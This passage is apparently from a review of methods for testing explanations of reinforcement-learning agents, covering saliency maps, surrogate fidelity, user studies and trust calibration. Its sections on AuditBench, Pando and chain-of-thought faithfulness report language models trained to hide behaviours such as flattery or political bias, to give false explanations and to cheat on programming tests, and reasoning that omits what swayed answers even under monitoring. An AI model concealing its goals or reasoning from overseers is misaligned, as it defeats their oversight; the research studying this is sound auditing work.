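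Blurring a patch of the screen leaves the game's state unchanged and may produce an image the game never would. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They tested three explanations with three kinds of saliency map.

The first was a well-known account of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight it, so people have inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not preserve it either. Atrey and colleagues measured the maps, not where the ball went, so the agent may still aim at some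 tunnels, but the highlighting is not evidence of a general skill at aiming at them.

The second explanation was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, might use the displayed score to guide its route, since the maps highlighted the score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, usually because it died sooner, yet the highlighting hardly changed. The score apparently did matter, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show how the agent used it or when changing it would harm the agent's performance.

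The third was that enemies in Amidar are highlighted more when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant link between distance and highlighting, but the two links ran in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, they found no link for any of the five.

Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory rather than explanatory. A map can help researchers decide what to test, but they need other evidence to support an explanation. Because the study covered only one agent per game, it shows that explanations based on saliency maps can be wrong, but not how often.

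Researchers can also find a problem without a map by changing the game. According to TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, agents' scores drop even when researchers make the games simpler, which suggests the agents had relied on details missing from the simpler versions.

### What high fidelity can hide

The usual check on a surrogate policy is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it makes the same choice as the original. Suppose that on every test map, the road with the sheep also has a fence. A surrogate that avoids fences then takes the same roads as a vehicle that avoids sheep. Its fidelity is 100%, but it wrongly explains the vehicle's choices as avoiding fences. A map with a fence and no sheep would expose the error, but more maps of the same kind would not.

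Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved with a similar example that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. They then tested this on people, using a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider past jail time and past failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that did the reverse, then fitted three surrogates to it.

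In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

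One surrogate led most of the students who saw it to reject the model, and another led most to accept it, although their fidelity differed by less than one percentage point. The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences between the groups are very large. All the students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

The misleading surrogates could imitate the model without using race or gender because other facts about a defendant partly reveal both. A developer could have exposed them by changing only a defendant's race, which would sometimes change the model's prediction but never the surrogate's. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these surrogates to deceive, but an honest developer who selects for fidelity could end up with a misleading one by accident, including when distilling a policy into a decision tree.

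### Scoring saliency maps

Saliency maps do not choose actions, so they need a different fidelity score. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) starts with a screen of black or random pixels and restores the real ones in small batches, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the network's output for the action it originally chose should recover quickly. The map's score is the area under the curve that plots this output as pixels are restored.

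The researchers tested five methods and a set of random maps on 1,000 states from each of four games. No method was always best. When the test started from a black screen, SARFA, which compares the chosen action with its alternatives, was the best at finding what favoured that action in three of the games. When the test started from a random screen, SARFA did worse than random maps in all four. SARFA had made its maps by covering parts of the picture with black. When the researchers switched it to blurring, its results improved on random screens but fell to about the level of random maps on black ones. A good score may therefore mean only that the map and the test hide pixels in the same way.

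Another check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether its maps change. If a map barely changes, it does not depend on what the network learned. Huber and colleagues randomized the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and made new maps after each step. Most methods passed, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method depended only weakly on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

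Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them made little difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's output made the maps much more sensitive to the network's weights. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong things.

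### Repairing a broken agent

Researchers who plant a fault in an agent know what a good explanation should reveal. Greydanus and colleagues did this with hint pixels, and Olson and colleagues with an agent that could not see its own ship. But such studies usually test one method on its own set of faults. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would test many methods on the same faults. It would score each method by how much it helps a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, repair the faulty agent.

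The coding agent gets the broken agent, its training code and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, run experiments and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. The score is the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken), limited to between 0 and 1

If the broken agent earns 20 points, a healthy one 60 and the repaired one 50, the score is 30/40 = 0.75.

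In one control, the coding agent works without an explanation method, and a method gets credit only for improving on this result. If the coding agent scored 0.6 without help, a method that raised the score to 0.75 would be credited with 0.15. In the other control, called the cheat oracle, the coding agent reads a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect that even then the repair will sometimes be imperfect, because the agent may know what is wrong but be unable to fix it.

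The candidate faults include the short-sighted treasure hunter and the reduced treasure reward described earlier. Others are a data-centre cooling agent whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, another cooling agent trained on summer weather but used in winter, and traffic lights that switch back and forth to increase throughput per second while queues grow. Some faults may be poor tests of explanations, since a coding agent could spot a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the code. The cooling agent used in winter is a more promising test because its code contains no error.

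Rachum and colleagues also predict that some methods will do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom instead of the cause. They designed EvalXRL but left its first trial to a later paper. Even a good score on EvalXRL would not show that a method helps people, because people may read explanations differently from a language model.

### Auditing tools against simple baselines

Rachum and colleagues argue for including a strong baseline by citing two language-model benchmarks that do have results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing them. An AI investigator could chat with a model, usually had one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, the right answer was among the ten guesses in 35.5% of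 runs.

The best tool reached 58.0%. It had another language model write many pieces of text for the target model to continue, so it needed no access to the network's internals. Tools that read or changed the activations helped on some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, these tools did worse on average than chat alone.

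Even a tool that found good evidence did not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored its tool, followed false leads from it, or failed to understand a clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions.

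In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the value of a tool from the value of asking the model. They trained 720 small language models to use a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models were taught to explain their answers with the true rule, some with a false rule about other facts, and some were not taught to explain them. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with extra information, and predicted its other answers.

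| What the auditor saw | True explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten answers and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten answers and the best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The model's own explanation was the most useful addition when it was true but slightly harmful when it was false. The best internal tool, which uses gradients to measure how much a small change in each input would change the output, helped in every case. Zhong and colleagues also tested other kinds of tools, but none beat the ten answers alone by more than half a point. Several of these tools' scores mostly reflected which fact the model was reading, rather than whether its rule used that fact.

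### When a model writes its own reasons

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers often add a cue that may sway the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions its influence. For example, a model might be asked about a vote on resettling refugees, along with a note that the user is conservative.

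In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues reported such tests on 15 models with downloadable weights. They put each cue either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a set of emails. They counted only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue. Among answers that followed the cue, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

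All 15 models recorded this decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also all recorded it more often when the cue stated the preference outright than when the model had to infer it. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of open-weight reasoning models, found a spread of 50 percentage points in faithfulness, which varied with model family, training and type of hint.

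Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models of early 2026 this way. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary for the answer on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. For general-purpose models, the figure was below 18%. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model can give a correct reason for an answer it could have reached without writing anything. Even when every written step is necessary, the text may omit the cue that swayed the answer.

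Gema and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helps a reader catch tailored answers, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the reader. With both the answer and the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the reasoning to the answer improved its score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

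## Testing whether people understand the agent

An accurate explanation is of little use to an operator who misreads it. To test whether people understand an agent, researchers can ask them questions about its behaviour and compare their answers with what it does. Asking people to rate their own understanding is easier, but these ratings often poorly predict how many questions they answer correctly.

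### Questions with checkable answers

Gyevnar and Towers list questions that researchers can use to test whether people understand an agent. In most studies, researchers ask people what the agent will do next. For the delivery vehicle, people might see a new map and predict which way it will turn. Researchers only have to run the policy to get the right answer, but people may find it easy to guess. If the vehicle heads for the goal on nine moves out of ten, someone who always predicts this will score 90% without knowing anything about the sheep. Predicting single moves is also weak evidence that someone understands an agent that makes thousands of them, and researchers cannot use this question to test explanations that reveal the next action.

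Asking people to name the agent's goal tests their understanding of longer stretches of behaviour. Researchers train several agents in the same game with different rewards, and people pick each agent's goal from a list. The goals have to produce visibly different behaviour. A vehicle trained to collect coins and one trained to make deliveries would take the same route on a map where every coin lies on the shortest road. Developers may care more about sub-goals, such as reaching a particular bridge, but researchers have no agreed way to define these, so they would have to label them by hand.

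Researchers can also ask participants which change to a situation would alter the agent's action. This is a poor test of counterfactual explanations, because such explanations usually show the answer.

In other tests, people choose the better of two agents, as in Amitai and Amir's study with Frogger, or look for a fault that the researchers planted. With two agents, a random guess has a 50% chance of being right. When Olson and colleagues asked people which Space Invaders agent was malfunctioning, they also allowed the answer "can't tell", so nobody had to guess.

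When people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, or how often the partners block each other or attempt the same job. But a team can score well without help from the explanation, so these measures also need a comparison group.

### Why ratings are not enough

Many researchers ask people to rate the explanations instead. Zhang and colleagues, for example, evaluated their causal graphs of an agent by asking participants whether the graphs helped them understand it, satisfied them and contained enough information. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings only show people's opinions and can depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. They would still collect ratings alongside test answers, because people with strong but false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who saw no explanation.

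People can rate one explanation higher but answer test questions better with another. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a motorway. Everyone made four predictions, then saw an explanation and made the same four again. The explanation always contained the same rules, presented as a decision tree, a program, a text or a simplified text.

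Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a scale from 0.2 to 1. A correct prediction added that rating to their score, and a wrong one subtracted it. The researchers then compared the totals before and after the explanation. Someone who answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.8 before the explanation and correctly with a confidence of 0.6 after it would gain 1.4.

After the explanation, people given the tree made significantly more correct predictions than people given either text, but people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, so the best format depends partly on who takes the test.

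Testing people before and after an explanation can also show whether it misled them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this with language models that explained their own answers. Some participants first predicted a model's next answer correctly, then changed their minds because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

### Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

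Towers and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second for each energy pill and each ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The researchers included this goal to see whether people would recognise behaviour that seems irrational.

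They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a scene from the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants picked which of the four goals they thought the agent had and rated their confidence. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, and a SARFA saliency map. After each set of four questions, participants rated how well that kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

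| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw the predicted rewards did better than this on average, but mainly because of the agent that tried to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign, and they did so 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three agents correctly about 30% of the time on average.

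When the explanation was a sentence naming the next action, people identified the agent that tried to survive 46.5% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the explanation worked, because they chose survival for 36% of all the questions with this explanation, whichever agent it described. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

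With SARFA maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. People have to guess why the highlighted objects matter to an agent, and Towers and colleagues point out that this only works if the network relies on the things people would expect to matter for each goal.

Even with the videos, people identified some agents more reliably than others. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunting one about as often as they recognised it, probably because both spend much of the game eating.

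People were often confident when they were wrong. Their confident answers based on SARFA maps were no more accurate than guessing. Accuracy rose clearly with confidence only for the videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding five answers marked "very unconfident".

The ratings also didn't show which explanations were most useful. People felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the sentence as from the video, but they were right about half as often with the sentence. They rated the predicted rewards lowest for understanding, confidence and ease, even though these led to the second-highest accuracy. A developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the sentence over the predicted rewards.

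### What a control group would have added

Towers and colleagues had no group that answered without an explanation. They used every scene with all four agents, so participants could not infer the goal from the scene alone, and 25% is the right benchmark for guessing without an explanation. But the most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, and any video of it might have helped as much. Researchers would need a control group that watches randomly chosen clips to find out whether showing a similar situation matters.

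They also conclude that the explanations made people overestimate their ability to identify goals. The study cannot show this because it had no control group, and people might have been just as overconfident without the explanations. A control group would also have shown how strongly people favour answers such as survival before they see any explanation.

People in control groups often do better than chance. When Singh and colleagues asked participants why a coffee-making agent had failed, those who saw explanations scored 59 percentage points above chance but only 38 points above the control group.

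### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) included a control group that saw no explanations. The other participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type, or both. All 124 participants had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of the objects around it, which may be enemies or friends. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the tank's target, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

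The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas, including that the agent maximises its score and prefers to attack enemies. Only the people who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, but this does not show that the combination was better than reward bars alone. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher as a group than everyone else. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant.

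Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

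People who saw both explanations did not show the same advantage in predicting what the agent would do, and results varied between decisions in ways that an overall average would have hidden. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate group and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, a member of the control group correctly predicted that the tank would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group were right, which left little room for explanations to help. At a few decisions, every group did no better than guessing.

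Using both explanations together also took more effort. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also report that people who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

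### Reward bars and policy summaries

Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars with policy summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, or whether it gave both equal priority. After exclusions, 127 people judged simulated drivers and 159 judged Pacman agents. Participants saw situations chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

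Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only for people who did not see reward bars. People who saw reward bars did about equally well whether the situations were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

Septon and colleagues suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars may help when an agent's priorities are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With the combination, 55% of people identified speed as its priority, compared with 44% of those who saw reward bars with random situations, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills, only 31% of people who saw the combination answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

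The researchers also suspect that reward bars suited their task too well, since people could almost read the answer from them. Success on this task therefore doesn't show that the same people could have predicted what a driver would do in traffic. The format also differed between the groups, as people with reward bars saw still images while the others saw videos.

Reward bars made people more accurate than videos did, but not noticeably more confident or satisfied. A study that collected only ratings would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

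### Making the result mean something

Low accuracy can mean that people did not understand the instructions. Septon and colleagues let people start only after they answered every quiz question correctly. They also excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Towers and colleagues let people continue if they got one of two opening questions right, and several participants later wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. Towers and colleagues would add attention checks and clearer descriptions if they repeated the study.

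People may also need practice using an explanation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), many participants were unsure how to use a tool for querying an agent's behaviour but found it easier after exploring it. A test that ends too early may measure how quickly people learn to use the explanation rather than what they can learn from it about the agent.

A short test also makes it easier to score well by guessing. With four questions and four possible answers to each, about 5 people in 100 would get at least three right by chance. In the Ms. Pacman study, 5 people did this with SARFA maps, 8 with the next action, 9 with predicted rewards and 44 with the videos. The group averages are still informative, but four questions are too few to tell whether a particular person understood the agent. Towers and colleagues suggest testing three kinds of explanation with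 ten or twelve questions each. With twelve questions, the chance of getting at least nine right by guessing is about 1 in 2,500.

Above all, the test task should match the decision people will have to make. An operator who must decide when to take the wheel should be asked to predict where the vehicle will fail, on maps the explanation did not include. A developer should be asked to identify a fault precisely enough to repair it. Success on an easier task may not carry over. Huber and colleagues found that counterfactual images helped people identify which objects mattered to a Pacman agent but did not help them choose the right agent for a job.

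## Testing whether explanations calibrate trust or persuade

Explanations sometimes raise people's trust, as in Singh and colleagues' study of failing agents. To test whether the added trust is deserved, researchers have to compare what people do when the agent is right with what they do when it is wrong. Few studies of learned policies have done this, so much of the evidence comes from research on AI advice in general.

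### Counting right and wrong acceptances

In a hypothetical example, the delivery vehicle recommends one of two roads on each of 100 trips and is right on 70. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation without an explanation, then does the same with explanations on 100 similar trips.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 70) | 56 | 66 |
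| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| All recommendations accepted | 65 | 90 |
| Trips on the right road | 77 | 72 |

Because there are only two roads, a trip goes right when the operator accepts a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The operator therefore gets 56 + 21 = 77 trips right without explanations and 66 + 6 = 72 with them. With explanations, the operator accepts 25 more recommendations and would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, but five more trips go wrong. Accepting every recommendation would get 70 trips right, so an operator who sees explanations improves on that by only two trips.

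*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI advice, measures the two kinds of mistake separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, which here rises from 30% to 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects, which falls from 20% to about 6%. The study counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since someone who had already chosen the same road is not relying on the advice. To measure this, researchers must ask for an answer before they show the recommendation.

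Explanations can be worth using even when they increase over-reliance. In the example, they lead the operator to accept 10 more right recommendations and 15 more wrong ones. The operator would be better off with the explanations if rejecting a right recommendation did more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. When the wrong road has a sheep on it, accepting the wrong recommendation is probably the more harmful error.

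The result also depends on how well the operator does alone. If there were many roads and the operator found the right one after only half of the justified rejections, the totals would be 66.5 without explanations and 69 with them. The explanations would then help, because an operator who often picks the wrong road gains from deferring even to an adviser that is wrong 30% of the time. The two totals would be equal if the operator found the right road after two thirds of the justified rejections.

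### Comparing a good agent with a bad one

To distinguish calibration from persuasion, a study needs at least two agents, one good and one bad, without labels that reveal which is which. Researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, pay them for correct outcomes, and record how often they accept each agent.

Suppose people who get no explanations hand over control on 60% of trips, whether the vehicle is safe or unsafe. Explanations that change this to 80% for the safe vehicle and 30% for the unsafe one improve calibration, while explanations that raise it to 80% for both only persuade people. Averaging over both vehicles would give 55% acceptance in the first case and 80% in the second, which might make the persuasive explanations look better. A study with only the safe vehicle would find 80% in both cases.

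Participants' pay should depend on the outcome, because otherwise they lose nothing by accepting bad advice. A bonus for following the agent would reward them for being persuaded. The agents should also look alike in ordinary footage, or participants will tell them apart without any explanation. Researchers can apply the same design to a single agent by comparing situations it handles well with situations it handles badly, such as maps without sheep and maps with sheep.

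The driving study by Huang and colleagues comes close to this design. People who had seen critical states were more inclined to take over from the weaker policy. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

However, nobody in that study took over the driving. The two policies also crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, so it is hard to say how much more people should have trusted one than the other.

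Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, consider it practically impossible to verify that people trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. They ask instead whether people trust the better of two image classifiers more. This is a sensible minimum, but someone could rank the classifiers correctly and still trust both far too much.

### What studies of learned policies measured

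Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that play Amidar. The agents played well only on boards almost identical to those they had trained on, and removing a single enemy made one agent play significantly worse. The researchers therefore built an interface that warns people when an agent is in a situation it is unlikely to handle well.

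The interface plots two numbers over the course of the game. One is the gap between the reward the network predicted and the reward the agent later earned. The other is the distance between the current state and the most similar one in training, measured in the network's own representation. The plot comes with a short written interpretation. Another panel shows altered boards, with a green border if the agent would still earn more than 75% of its usual score and a red border otherwise. The first number can be computed only after the game ends, so an operator could not have it in time to act.

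Eighteen people watched three agents, some with the interface and some with only the game. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.32 with the interface and 2.6 without it. The abstract reports this increase as statistically significant, but the results section reports it as not significant (p = 0.058). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. User acceptance did rise significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02, but all four acceptance questions were about whether the interface was useful and easy to use, so this result does not show that people would accept the agent.

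The trust questionnaire has a similar problem. If the warnings work, people should give higher ratings for whether they can judge when to trust the player, but perhaps lower ratings for whether the player performs well. An average of such items can't show whether people trusted these brittle agents too much. The people with the interface had also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others. In the study's best test of calibration, people used 36 still images to predict how well each agent would do. Those with the interface did only slightly better, and Druce and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

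Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, ran a much larger study with 270 people, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The study used safe and unsafe agents, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes changed their actions. The safe agents had a second policy or a training method that kept them out of danger, and the unsafe ones had no such protection. The explanation was a diagram of grouped situations, connected by the agent's actions and labelled with its expected reward and collision risk.

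Shefin and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean that their explanations match the agent and that people understand them. They asked participants what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed, but did not ask them to rely on one. With the full explanation, participants got 77.4% of answers right for safe agents and 60.4% for unsafe ones. With an older diagram that lacked the reward and risk figures, they got 73.7% and 60.4%, so the new figures did not help people understand the unsafe agents, which were the most likely to fail.

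Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents. On average across the three protection methods, 81% chose correctly with the full explanation, 84% with the older diagram and 70% with the reward and risk figures alone. But they had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so many might have chosen correctly without any explanation. The study had no group without explanations to test this.

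The diagrams were often wrong. They correctly predicted the agent's action 63% of the time when nobody was attacking it and between 32% and 43% of the time in the other tests. The study shows that people can learn something about an agent's safety from such diagrams and videos together, but not whether they would take over from the agent at the right moments.

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured the results of people's decisions. Its agent advises people on where to move on a grid, such as a taxi driver looking for passengers. It predicts where requests will come from, and a learned policy then recommends a move. The explanation combines a heat map of demand, arrows showing the policy's choice in every cell, and a list of the facts that most influenced the prediction. Players who saw this explanation earned more, decided faster and were more satisfied than players who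 saw a set of saliency maps.

Schleibaum and colleagues assume an adviser that seeks the highest reward and does not deceive. People who follow such an adviser more often will tend to earn more, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. The experiment shows that one explanation worked better than another in this game, but to show calibration it would also have needed an adviser whose advice people should ignore. Explanations also do not always raise trust. The causal explanations of the StarCraft II agent, for example, left it unchanged.

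### Evidence from other kinds of AI

Research on AI advice in general has larger samples but mostly concerns programs that classify a single case. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of 97 user studies, found that explanations had mixed effects on trust and on how well people and AI performed together, but neither result shows whether the trust was deserved.

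Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people who received AI predictions with explanations were more accurate than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. The advantage shrank to 0.09 when the comparison group also received the predictions, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. At 0.09, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with predictions alone about 52.5% of the time.

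The 0.09 is based on 7,706 participants. The estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between highlighting important inputs, showing similar examples and showing counterfactuals. An average near zero can also occur when explanations help in some settings and harm in others. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies.

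Feedback may be one reason results differ. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. The original analysis had found that the combination did worse on average and explanations did not change this. Berger and colleagues separated the experiments where people learned the right answer after each decision from those where they did not.

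With explanations but no feedback, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people need to see explanations fail to learn which ones to doubt. But only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The typical study gave people about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback, which is a poor setting for learning when to trust an AI.

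Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about an AI's limits calibrates their trust. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a saliency map. Beforehand, some people saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. People then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for those who estimated best.

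Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Disclosing the limits did affect the ratings of individual predictions, compared with showing no examples. But it significantly affected calibration on only three of the six performance measures that the researchers compared with people's trust. After they accounted for differences between participants, disclosure had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire. People's ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy had correlations from 0.87 to 0.93, so asking all three questions added little.

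Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because people never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues report that which 15 images people saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, and they suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because if everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose set was 70% accurate would look well calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate would not. The study measured only judgements, so it can't show whether disclosing limits would stop anyone from following a wrong prediction.

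### Making errors cheap to find

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* makes this argument against the view that over-reliance is an unavoidable human bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the paper's experiments, in which an AI told people which exit of a maze was correct. Some people also got turn-by-turn directions. Others saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and in the simplest version the line changed colour where it ran through a wall.

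The directions did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. In easy mazes, the coloured line did not reduce it either, because people could check the answer without it. Explanations should therefore help most when the task is hard but a mistake in the explanation is easy to see.

Whether an explanation makes checking worthwhile depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a correct decision earns 10 cents, the advice is wrong 30% of the time, and checking always finds and corrects the error. Checking is then worth 3 cents on average, so it becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces the effort from the equivalent of 5 cents to 1. If the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and almost no explanation will make it easy enough to be worthwhile. People may then reasonably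 stop checking, which is a problem if the rare errors are serious.

By this standard, many explanations of learned policies are unpromising. An explanation of a policy is usually about future events, so an operator can easily check it only if it makes a claim about something the operator can see now or will see soon. For example, an operator can compare a route drawn on the map with the sheep in view, but cannot check a bar that shows the expected penalty for collisions, because the operator does not know the true figure.

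Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance even when explanations were available. People who have already worked out an answer have done much of the checking, and they can look again where the AI disagrees. They may also cling to a wrong answer because they have committed to it, so researchers should measure under-reliance as well. The method suits an operator who decides whether to hand over a trip, but it would be too slow for one who supervises every turn.

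People may dislike the methods that help them most. In a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, the most helpful design received the least favourable ratings.

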